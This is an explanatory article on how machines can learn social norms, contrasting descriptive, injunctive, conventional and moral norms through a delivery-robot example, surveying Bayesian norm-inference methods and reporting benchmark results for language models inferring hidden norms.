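# Learning norms from human majorities or from other agents' behaviour

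## What norms are and what it means for a machine to learn one

A norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group share. Norms govern how people queue, greet one another, split a bill and pass on a staircase, and few of them are written down. Norm learning is how a newcomer works out a group's norms. In artificial intelligence research, the newcomer is a machine, such as a robot in a nursing home or a program that deals with people and other programs. The subject draws on social psychology, moral philosophy, game theory and computer science, which use "norm" for several different things. A machine has to distinguish these things because they give it different reasons to act, and sometimes none.

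A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels from the lobby of an apartment building to the flats and records what the residents do. After some weeks, four regularities stand out.

- Nearly everyone keeps to the right on the stairs.
- Nearly everyone takes coffee at ten.
- Nearly everyone props open a fire door on the second floor, though nearly everyone says that it should stay shut.
- Nearly everyone shuns one tenant, who has done nothing to deserve it, and nearly everyone approves of shunning him.

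The four behaviours look alike if we only count how many residents do them. A robot that copied whatever most residents do would keep right, stop work at ten, wedge the fire door open and leave the tenant's parcels in the lobby.

### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a study of littering in public places, argued that earlier research on norms had given mixed results because it did not distinguish between two kinds. A descriptive norm is what most members of a group do in a given situation, or what people believe most of them do. An injunctive norm is what most members approve or disapprove of. Cialdini and colleagues noted that the two sometimes conflict.

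In the building, the descriptive and injunctive norms conflict at the fire door. The descriptive norm is to prop it open and the injunctive norm is to keep it shut, so a robot that has only counted open doors has not learned the injunctive norm. Coffee at ten is only a descriptive norm, since nobody minds if a resident has tea at eleven. The two kinds of norm agree in the case of the shunned tenant. Conflicts like the one at the fire door also occur on a larger scale. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated.

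The difference matters even if an observer only wants to predict behaviour. In the littering experiments of *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and littered places, while drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much less general effect. So what a resident does at the fire door may depend on which norm she has in mind.

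People tend to infer that others approve of a behaviour from how common it is. *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues, reports an earlier study of this by Bicchieri and Kuang. For positive behaviours, participants inferred "most people endorse it" from "most people do it" more readily than the reverse. Results for negative behaviours were more mixed, and in about 45 per cent of cases the inference from common to endorsed was the weaker of the two.

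### Conventions and habits

Most residents keep right on the stairs, and most take coffee at ten. The two behaviours differ in why each person does them, and the robot could watch for a year without seeing that difference.

Keeping right is a convention, a regularity that solves a coordination problem where a different regularity would have worked as well if everyone had followed it. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1969), whose definition Bicchieri quotes. In a convention, almost everyone conforms, and almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform. People have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. If almost everyone conforms, almost everyone wants any one more person to conform too. The same would be true of some alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, if almost everyone followed that instead. Lewis adds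 that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The condition about an alternative regularity makes a convention arbitrary, since keeping left would get the residents up and down just as well.

On Bicchieri's account, a convention that is already in place survives without common knowledge, so long as each person expects enough others to conform and would do worse by deviating alone. This weaker requirement is easier for a machine to meet, because it can form an expectation about the next person on the stairs without modelling what people know about each other's knowledge.

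Drinking coffee at ten doesn't depend on other people in this way. A resident drinks it because she is tired by then, and she would continue if her neighbours stopped. Bicchieri's own example is wearing a winter coat in Pittsburgh. Everyone expects everyone else to wear one, but nobody puts one on because of that expectation. The habit therefore differs from the convention in what each person would do if the others stopped.

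Researchers use "descriptive norm" in different senses, which causes confusion. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), Bicchieri reserves the term for patterns that people follow because others do, and she warns that this usage is unconventional. By her definition, having coffee at ten is a custom and not a norm of any kind. Cialdini and colleagues use the term more broadly. Their sense is better suited to a robot that observes people, because the robot can count what people do long before it has any information about their reasons.

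### Social norms and moral norms

Conventions pay for themselves, since anyone who breaks one alone loses by it. Many other rules ask people to give something up, and for these Bicchieri keeps the term social norm. Her definition in *The Rules We Live By* concerns a behavioural rule $R$, a population $P$ and a type of situation $S$ in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain by cooperating. $R$ is a social norm in $P$ if a sufficiently large part of $P$ consists of people who meet two conditions:

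1. **Contingency.** The person knows that $R$ exists and applies to situations of type $S$.
2. **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to conform to $R$ in such situations on condition that
   - (a) *empirical expectations*: she believes that a sufficiently large part of $P$ conforms to $R$; and either
   - (b) *normative expectations*: she believes that a sufficiently large part of $P$ expects her to conform; or
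   - (b′) *normative expectations with sanctions*: she believes that a sufficiently large part of $P$ expects her to conform, prefers that she does, and may sanction her behaviour.

A sanction can be as slight as a disapproving remark, and it can also be a reward. The expectation in (b) concerns obligation, so it does not cover prudent advice. For example, neighbours who think a resident ought to diet for her health do not hold it against her if she doesn't.

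A small game shows why the preference has to be conditional. Suppose two neighbours can each take in the other's parcels or not bother, with the payoffs Bicchieri uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both help, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each neighbour gets more by not bothering, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two people who care only about these payoffs end up with 1 each. Someone who follows a norm of helping, and whose expectations are met, ranks mutual help first, mutual neglect second, exploiting a helper third and being exploited last. Her best reply is now to do whatever her neighbour does. The norm has turned a dilemma into a coordination problem, but only for people who expect enough others to go along. When that expectation fails, they go back to not bothering, which fits the experiments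 Bicchieri cites, in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

A social norm can therefore exist without anyone following it, whereas a convention cannot. "Keep the fire door shut" may be such a norm. Perhaps enough residents know the rule and would follow it if they expected the others to, but nobody follows it because nobody expects the others to. Shunning the tenant, by contrast, is a social norm that the residents follow. Each resident sees the others shun him, believes they think she should too, and can guess what they would say if she stopped to chat with him.

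Lawless argues in *Social Norms and Social Practices* that theories like Bicchieri's, which reduce norms to what individuals expect and prefer, wrongly give individuals' attitudes priority over the norms themselves. If he is right, a perfect survey of the residents' attitudes would be evidence about the building's norms but would not settle what they are.

A moral norm is a standard that people take to hold whether or not the group follows or accepts it. For Bicchieri, commitment to a moral norm is, at least in principle, unconditional, so a person's reason for not killing is not that others refrain from it. She distinguishes moral norms from social norms by people's attitudes towards them, and leaves open whether moral norms exist beyond people's reasons for following them. The same rule can therefore be a social norm for one resident and a moral norm for her neighbour. A resident who would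 keep shunning the tenant even if everyone else relented treats the shunning as a moral matter, and so does the one resident who greets him every morning, but the classification doesn't determine which of them is right.

### Two components for a machine to estimate

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, turn these ideas into a definition that an engineer could use. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand that the others follow it too. The first condition is the prevalence component and the second is the normative demand component. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people do it and demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody demands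 it. Sanctions are common where demand is strong, but the definition does not require them.

Norms vary in how strongly they demand or discourage an action. English expresses this strength with phrases ranging from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden". Malle and colleagues represent it as a number attached to an action in a context, with 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed. The context is essential. When they asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the answers were specific to the scene.

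| Regularity | Do most residents do it? | Do they demand it of each other? | Would a resident go on if the others stopped? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping right on the stairs | Yes | Mildly | No | Convention |
| Coffee at ten | Yes | No | Yes | Habit |
| Propping the fire door | Yes | No, they say the opposite | Probably, it saves effort | Descriptive norm at odds with an injunctive one |
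| Shunning the tenant | Yes | Yes | Some would | Social norm, for some a moral norm |

The fire door is a problem for this scheme. The demand is to keep it shut, but the prevalent behaviour is to prop it open, so the building has no norm about the door under the 2019 definition. Bicchieri's definition allows a norm that people don't follow. Malle and colleagues describe one proposal that treats prevalence as the uncertainty around the demand estimate, formally a confidence interval. That would seem to make a clear rule that people break look like an unclear rule, and a robot needs to tell the two apart. The robot could also fill in the tenant's whole row correctly without learning that the shunning is wrong.

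### Reasons to conform

Whether the robot should act on its estimates depends in part on the purpose of conforming. The usual starting point is a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955, which *Diagnosing Norms* sets out. Informational conformity is doing as others do because their behaviour is evidence of what is correct. Normative conformity is doing as others do to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. (This sense of "normative" differs from the one in Bicchieri's "normative expectations", which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do.) A single act can involve both kinds of conformity. Bicchieri's example is a woman who buys uncomfortable high heels partly because the fashionable crowd shows her what is in fashion, and partly because she wants to belong to that crowd.

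The two kinds of reason are easier to tell apart in the robot's case. If the residents all avoid one lift, they probably know something about it, which gives the robot an informational reason to avoid it too. If they grumble at machines that hum in the corridor after ten at night, the robot has a normative reason to be quiet, at least if it needs their goodwill to do its job. The tenant's case shows how each kind of reason can mislead. A newcomer might take the shunning as evidence that the man did something terrible, or might join in to stay on good terms with the others.

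### Predicting, complying and endorsing

"The robot has learned the norm" can mean that it predicts the norm, complies with it or endorses it. A robot predicts a norm when it forecasts what people will do, approve of and punish. It complies when it acts as the norm requires. It endorses the norm when it accepts it as a good standard and lets that count in deciding how to act, what to teach others and which breaches to object to.

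What people do often differs from what they support. *Diagnosing Norms* reproduces survey figures on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. In Sudan in 2006, prevalence was 89.3 per cent and support was 23.7 per cent. In Chad in 2004, prevalence was 44.9 per cent and support was 49.4 per cent. Bicchieri could not tell from these figures alone why so many Sudanese women went along with a practice they did not support, because the surveys had asked about their attitudes but not about what they expected of one another.

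A machine can behave in line with a norm without having any representation of it. Malle and colleagues count an agent as complying with a norm only if it knows that people follow and demand the behaviour, and acts as it does for that reason. By this standard, a robot trained with rewards to stay on the right is not yet complying with a norm. It cannot say what it has learned, and when keeping right conflicts with making way for a stretcher, it cannot recognise that two norms are in conflict. Malle and colleagues make this criticism of several techniques for learning from observed behaviour or from rewards.

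A sensible robot would predict all four of the building's regularities but treat them differently. It would keep right, schedule deliveries around the coffee break without taking one, plan its route assuming the fire door is open but never wedge it open itself, and bring the tenant his parcels. None of this follows from the counts it started with. The robot would also need answers to three questions. The first is whose behaviour it should learn from, since other robots may already work in the building and their habits are easier to record than the residents'. The second is what people or machines have to communicate, beyond simply acting, before a newcomer can tell a rule from a habit or a lapse. The third is whether the robot could aim at agreement with the group for its own sake, or only as a means to things such as safe stairs and residents who will let it in.

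## How an agent can infer a norm from behaviour

The simplest way to learn norms by watching is to count what people do and treat the most common behaviour as the rule. Some early systems did roughly this. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a project called EMIL, in which an agent could take behaviour A for a norm because A was more prevalent than B in the same context.

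Counting can be enough if the agent only has to predict what others will do. *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents* (Metcalf, Theobald and Apostoloff, 2018) uses a game in which several programs add blocks to one tower, which collapses if two place a block in the same turn. The learner predicted each program's next move from its previous one, then adjusted the prediction for what the others were likely to do. Its accuracy ranged from 63 to 100 per cent, depending on how random the other programs were, and it learned to take turns. Some programs were passive and others aggressive. The learner did not need to determine whether a program held back because it was passive or because it followed a turn-taking rule, and its model did not separate the two.

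An agent can't tell whether it should follow a pattern of behaviour just by counting how often people follow it, because shared goals, habits and physical obstacles can produce the same counts as a norm. In an apartment building, nearly everyone who enters the lobby walks to the lift because they live upstairs, and nearly everyone has coffee at ten out of habit. If nobody uses the back stairs, perhaps a wall blocks them. Counting also misses norms that rarely apply. Making way for a stretcher may be the strictest rule in the building, but a month of records might not contain a single case of it.

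Counts of observed behaviour don't include a baseline for how people would behave if there were no norm. Most of the work in norm inference goes into finding that baseline.

### Crossing the lawn

Suppose a lawn lies between a car park and an office, and walking across it saves time. A robot is trying to infer whether there is a norm against crossing. It assumes that 90 per cent of people would cross if there were no norm, and 20 per cent would if there were one. Most lawns have no such norm, so the robot starts with a probability of 1 per cent that this one does.

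Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that there is a norm divided by the probability that there isn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{norm}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{no norm}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{norm})}{P(\text{no norm})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{norm})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no norm})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Eighty per cent of people walk round the lawn if there is a norm and 10 per cent do if there isn't, so the ratio is 8 for each person who walks round. The odds of a norm start at 1 to 99. The probability of a norm rises to about 7 per cent after one person walks round, 39 per cent after two and 84 per cent after three. Five people in a row multiply the odds by $8^5 = 32{,}768$, which brings the probability to about 99.7 per cent.

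Then a sixth person cuts across. The likelihood ratio for crossing is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the probability falls to about 98.7 per cent. The drop is small because the robot allowed for some rule-breaking from the start.

When few people are tempted to do something, their not doing it is only weak evidence of a norm. Suppose now that the lawn is out of the way and crossing it saves almost nothing, so only 5 per cent of people would cross without a norm, and 1 per cent with one. Five people in a row walk round, as before. Each of them multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and together they raise its probability from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. It would take more than a hundred people walking round to make a norm more likely than not.

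The calculation can mislead because it treats the five people as independent. If four of them were following the first, the robot has seen only one independent decision, and the probability should be closer to 7 per cent than to 99.7.

The robot also considers only two explanations. Suppose it allows a 5 per cent chance that the grass is waterlogged, and that only 20 per cent of people would cross waterlogged grass. After it sees five people keep off the grass, the probability of a norm is about 17 per cent and the probability of waterlogged ground is about 83 per cent. Watching more people doesn't help, because they would behave the same way under either explanation, so the odds stay at 1 to 5. The robot needs a case where people would behave differently under the two explanations, such as a dry day or someone in rubber boots.

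### Finding the baseline in other people's plans

The example gave the 90 per cent figure, but a real observer has to work it out. One way is to use knowledge of what else people could have done. Oren and Meneguzzi first presented such a method at a workshop in 2013 (*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, 2020). Earlier methods had learned norms from signs of punishment, which works badly in a society where most agents comply. Oren and Meneguzzi wanted to learn from the compliant agents.

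The observer knows the plans available to everyone, such as all the routes between two cities. It watches an agent act, works out the agent's goal and plan, and generates every other plan that would have reached that goal from the same starting point. Anything that appears only in the alternatives becomes a possible prohibition. Whatever the agent did clearly isn't forbidden and may be obligatory. Over many observations, the observer strikes out possible obligations that some agents skipped and possible prohibitions that some agents ignored. In one example, a norm forbids travellers to pass through London. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change there but never do, London stays on the list of possible prohibitions.

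The basic version assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so it drops the prohibition if a single traveller is seen in London. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and accepts the norm if the ratio passes a threshold. This tolerates some violations but brings back part of the problem with counting. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledged that their method would report false obligations where agents had no alternative, or where one option was simply better for them. They also reported that in unpublished tests on a simulated road network, with drivers who always complied, the method produced many false obligations when it had data on few journeys.

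Three years later both of them worked with Cranefield and Savarimuthu on the Bayesian method, which replaces the tallies with likelihood ratios. Cranefield and colleagues represented the environment as a network of places that agents travel through. The candidate norms were six types of obligations and prohibitions, such as "never visit this place" or "after this place, go directly to that one". The observer tracked each candidate's odds against the hypothesis that there were no norms.

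To compute the likelihoods, the observer imagines an agent that first decides whether to comply. If it decides to comply, it picks at random from the plans that break no norm. Otherwise it picks at random from all its plans. If $c$ is the rate of compliance and all plans are equally attractive, the probability of seeing path $o$ under norm $n$ is

$$p(o\mid n)=c\,\frac{\text{compliant plans containing } o}{\text{all compliant plans}}+(1-c)\,\frac{\text{plans containing } o}{\text{all plans}}$$

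A traveller can choose among four routes, two of which go through a courtyard. Without a norm, each route has a probability of 0.25. If there is a norm against entering the courtyard and 99 per cent of agents comply, each route round it has a probability of about 0.5. Each trip round the courtyard therefore roughly doubles the observer's odds that the norm exists, and each trip through it divides them by 100. If the observer assumes 70 per cent compliance instead, a trip through the courtyard only cuts the odds to 30 per cent of their previous value. If none of the four routes goes through the courtyard, the trip leaves the odds unchanged. Likewise, avoiding a lawn that nobody wants to cross is not evidence of a norm against crossing it.

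In the experiments, the learner watched an agent that knew the norms travel through a network of 35 places. Recall was the share of permitted plans that the learner also considered permitted. Precision was the share of the learner's own plans that complied with the real norms. After 20 observations, when the agent ignored the norms 1 per cent of the time, recall was about 96 per cent and precision about 65 per cent. When the agent ignored them 30 per cent of the time, recall was 85 per cent and precision 67 per cent. An older data-mining method and the 2013 plan-recognition method did far worse because they ruled out plans that the real norms allowed. At the 1 per cent rate, the data-mining method's recall was 5 per cent and the plan-recognition method's was zero.

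The comparison has limits. Cranefield and colleagues wrote the test norms in the language of their own method, which they noted might disadvantage the other methods. The observer also had signs of sanctions as a second source of evidence. With a precision of 65 per cent, about a third of the plans the learner then chose still broke a norm.

Even perfect data can support two norms equally. If an agent can get from one place to another only by the left path or the right path, a ban on going left and a duty to go right produce the same journeys. Cranefield and colleagues used odds partly for this reason, since ordinary probabilities would require the candidate norms to be mutually exclusive.

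### Which norms the learner can consider

A Bayesian learner can't discover a norm that isn't among its candidates. The 2016 experiment started from a fixed list of 1,932 norms, seven of them real. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of rules. The grammar also sets the prior probabilities. "No norm" gets 0.5, and simpler rules get higher priors than complicated ones.

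The learner searches this space at random. It starts with one rule, changes part of it, and tends to keep the change if the new rule accounts better for the behaviour, given its prior. In the test, a simulated robot arm cleared coloured blocks from a table under one norm. After placing a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could go in zone 3. The search ranked this norm or an equivalent first when the arm ignored norms no more than 25 per cent of the time. Above that rate, "no norm" was sometimes ranked as the better explanation. The test used only three trials at each setting, and the learner knew the rate of non-compliance in advance. The searches also failed to settle on a stable distribution, so the method was better at finding a good candidate than at estimating its probability.

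Both studies used simulations in which the experimenters knew the right answer. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, instead applied the Bayesian method to a year of news reports about dealings between governments. They extracted 513,906 sequences of events, such as consulting, threatening or cooperating, and tested 1,640 candidate norms. Because no list exists of every plan open to a foreign ministry, they trained a statistical model on the same events to predict the next event, and used it as a baseline.

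A total of 173 candidates did better than the hypothesis of no norms. The strongest was an obligation to consult the other country. Governments fulfilled it in 22.5 per cent of sequences, and expressions of disapproval followed about 1 per cent of the failures. This is hard to see as a norm in any ordinary sense. The method estimated each candidate's compliance rate from the data, so a candidate could score well despite low compliance if it captured a pattern that the baseline had missed. Consultation is common in diplomacy, and it will look like an obligation if the baseline predicts it poorly.

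Murali and colleagues raised a similar worry, citing a distinction between "normal" and "normative" behaviour. They thought the sanctions gave some reason to regard their findings as normative, but called the work a first step that social scientists would need to check. The sanctions are weak support because they are so rare and because governments criticise each other for many different reasons.

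### Separating norms from desires

People seem to make this kind of inference easily. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, begin with the example of a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray to the far end of the room. That person may like returning trays, or there may be a norm. Tan and Ong propose that people tell these explanations apart by treating desires as belonging to individuals and norms as shared by everyone in the setting. One person who returns a tray might just be tidy, but it is less likely that everyone in the room is, so a norm becomes the better explanation as more people return their trays.

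They tested three versions of this theory, which differ in how a norm affects behaviour. In the first, a norm changes people's desires and also affects their behaviour directly. In the second, it affects their behaviour directly without changing their desires. In the third, it affects their behaviour only by changing their desires.

The experiment had 200 participants in the United States and used two stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker may ask him to return it. In the other, a pedestrian drops some paper and an onlooker may ask her to pick it up. Some participants estimated how likely each act was, given various desires and the presence or absence of a norm. Tan and Ong put these estimates into the models and computed what someone should conclude after seeing the acts. They then compared the results with the conclusions of other participants.

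Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after seeing the onlooker object. In the littering story, the first model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the second and 0.83 for the third. The correlation was 0.77 for a model that included desires but not norms, and 0.46 for one that included norms but not desires. These results fit the idea that people keep track of both desires and norms.

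The results for the tray story were less clear. The third model did best, at 0.98, although participants' own estimates implied that norms affect behaviour directly, which contradicts that model. The model without norms did as well as the first model, at 0.94. Tan and Ong suggested that participants may differ in how they think norms work. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norms existed, so compliance could do little to raise their confidence. The question also named the norm, so the experiment shows how people revise their belief in a familiar norm, which is easier than finding an unfamiliar one.

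### Learning several norms at once

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) builds artificial agents on the same idea. Its framework extends the Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act over a series of turns, each action changes the situation, and each agent receives its own rewards. In a norm-augmented Markov game, a norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied with the norm and 1 if it has violated it. Each agent has beliefs about which norms the whole group follows, and incurs an internal penalty for breaking norms it believes in.

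The central assumption is that everyone else knows a shared set of norms and follows them nearly all the time. This means the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the norms, and can pool its observations of all of them. Oldenburg and Tan recognised that the assumption can be false, since the others may be guessing too.

For each candidate norm $\nu$, the learner calculates how valuable each possible action $a$ would be to an agent that wants rewards and obeys $\nu$. Call this value $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ in situation $s$. It assumes that agents usually choose the more valuable actions, and updates its belief in the norm accordingly:

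$$\pi(a\mid s,\nu)\propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)},\qquad P_{\text{new}}(\nu)\propto \pi(a\mid s,\nu)\,P_{\text{old}}(\nu)$$

In a simplified case, an agent stands beside an apple on someone else's land and can take it or leave it. As in the experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. Without a norm against taking the apple, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the agent takes it. With the norm, the two values cancel out and the chance is 50 per cent. Each time the learner sees the apple refused, the odds that the norm exists are multiplied by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.9. Ten refusals would raise the learner's probability for the norm from its starting value of 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, the level at which the learner begins to comply. The learner has to know what the others want, because the 73 per cent baseline is calculated from their rewards.

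Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in an environment adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of multi-agent games. Agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including rules about taking apples, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps while considering 68 candidate rules.

On average, the newcomer accepted 83 per cent of the real norms within those 300 steps (a recall of 0.83), but about two thirds of the rules it accepted were false (a precision of 0.32). If both averages held in a single run, it would have accepted about thirteen rules, four of them real. A quarter of the way through, recall was 0.25 and precision was 0.47, so as the newcomer watched for longer, it found more of the real norms, but a larger share of the rules it accepted were false.

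Some of the false norms concerned situations that never arose. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The others kept cleaning the river, so it never got that dirty and nobody had a chance to break such a rule. By the reasoning of the lawn example, the absence of violations should not have counted as evidence for the rule. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A rule about a river that is over 40 per cent dirty covers some of the same cases as a rule about one that is over 30 per cent dirty, but the newcomer updated each rule separately, so accepting one did not lower its confidence in the other.

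The newcomer also tended to miss a real norm. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer's final confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4, because it took failure to pay as a sign that there was no duty to pay. A person who saw the farmer running after the cleaner would probably guess what the farmer was trying to do.

Oldenburg and Tan compared these 300 steps with the millions that model-free methods need. A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour through reward and punishment, without representing any rule. The figure for model-free learning comes from earlier publications, not from a test on the same task. The Bayesian learner also began with a model of the environment, knowledge of the rewards and a short list of well-formed rules, and it needed more computation at each step.

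In a further experiment, older agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. Most obligations applied to one role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents in this experiment also redrew the norms they would follow, according to their current beliefs, and sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, which gave the next generation less to observe.

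The last experiment put three learners together with no established norms. They tried out rules they thought might exist, took each other's behaviour as evidence, and ended up agreeing on several. Many of these rules, such as not moving while facing east, served no purpose. Agents that all assume a shared norm exists can therefore create one by looking for it. An observer who arrived later would find a real regularity but could not tell from it that the rule had started as a mistake.

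The methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline and in what they take for granted.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Assumption about compliance | Candidate norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren and Meneguzzi | Other plans for the same goal | Complete in the basic version, above a threshold in the extended one | All obligations and prohibitions about known tasks and states |
| Cranefield and colleagues | Random choice among known plans | A known rate | A finite list of six types |
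| Cranefield and Dhiman | Random choice among possible moves | A known rate | Anything the grammar can generate |
| Murali and colleagues | Statistical model of past events | A rate estimated for each candidate | 1,640 obligations and prohibitions |
| Tan and Ong | People's own estimates | Likelihoods that participants supply | One named norm per story |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Planning for known rewards | Nearly everyone complies and knows the norms | 68 rules |

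### The four regularities in the apartment building

The delivery robot can now do more than count, though how much more depends on the case.

In the example of coffee at ten, what the robot infers depends on its baseline, which is how it expects people to behave without a norm. If the robot knows that people get tired by mid-morning and like coffee, it expects them to drink coffee at ten with or without a norm. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the robot rightly concludes nothing about a norm. If it assumes that people are equally likely to take a break at any hour, the same behaviour looks like a strict obligation. Seeing a resident who dislikes coffee turn up at ten would be more informative, since she would have a reason to come only if others expected her to.

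Keeping right on the stairs is easier to detect. Suppose that half of all people would keep right without a shared rule, and 95 per cent would with one. Seeing ten people in a row keep right would then raise the probability of a rule from 1 per cent to about 86 per cent. But the robot still can't tell whether the rule is a convention, because the others haven't stopped following it. It could partly test this by watching someone who is alone on the stairs late at night.

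The method provides little evidence in the fire door case. Propping the door open saves effort, so perhaps 95 per cent of residents would do it if there were no norm. If there were a norm to keep the door shut but few people followed it, perhaps 90 per cent would still prop it open. Seeing nine residents prop the door open and one close it therefore raises the probability of the norm only from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A learner that assumes high compliance does worse, because it treats each propped door as strong evidence that no such norm exists. Residents express their disapproval in what they say about the door, which a robot that only watches their movements will miss.

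The probability of a norm is highest in the case of the shunned tenant. Suppose that 70 per cent of residents would normally greet a neighbour in the lobby, and 5 per cent would if there were a norm against it. After ten residents pass the tenant in silence, the probability of a norm is about 99.9 per cent, provided that they decided independently and that the robot has ruled out other explanations, such as the tenant having quarrelled with each of them. The one resident who does greet him counts as a violator and lowers the probability to about 98.6 per cent.

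## How well current AI systems infer unfamiliar norms

The learners described so far started with a list or grammar of possible norms and a model of how people would behave without them. A language model, a program trained to predict text, starts with neither, but its training text includes a great deal about how people behave. This is often sufficient for familiar norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compares models' estimates of how Americans judge everyday behaviour with the average judgment of real people. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those averages and GPT-5's for 91 per cent, and both models did better than nearly every individual person.

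These scores measure what a model already knows, but to learn a new norm after training, a model has to propose a rule, check it against what it sees, and drop it when the observations don't fit. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of cultural norms for mostly presenting fixed situations, whereas people learn norms through repeated exposure and the reactions of others.

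Testing a model on a familiar norm can't show whether it learned the norm by observing others. A model that waits its turn at a counter may have learned about queues in training. Researchers therefore use arbitrary norms, sometimes called "silly rules", such as a rule that the queue must bend one step to the left. A model can't have learned from its training text that a particular group follows such a rule. However, people often guess a norm from its purpose, which is impossible when the norm has none. Scores on arbitrary norms may therefore understate how well a model would infer norms in an ordinary workplace.

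### The NormGym test

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden norm. The community lives on a grid laid out as a public place, such as a café or a library. It has 6 to 10 agents, including the newcomer, and each belongs to one of three groups marked by shirt colour. A language model controls the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the rest. The newcomer has a two-part task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It is physically able to break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each part of the task and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels out the full reward for the task.

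There are 50 norms in four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent moves, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared resources, for example by assigning each shirt colour its own door.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it sees a picture of the scene and a text description, chooses a move, and writes down its current belief about the norm and how confident it is. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. The last belief is then frozen, and the newcomer plays three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm. A run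 counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes both parts of the task without a single violation.

The table gives joint success in per cent. The columns for the four families cover the café only.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
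| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, achieved 95.7 per cent of its goals, and its failures came mostly from breaking the norm on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. The gap was widest for queues. The model could stand in a queue of almost any shape once it knew the shape, but it seldom worked the shape out by watching. Scores fell only slightly in new places, which suggests that a learned norm was fairly easy to carry over.

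The human score of 88 per cent is based on only the best result for each norm, which Li and colleagues reported because they wanted to show that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. An average person might score well below 88 per cent, so we can't use the figure to judge how far the models are behind people in general.

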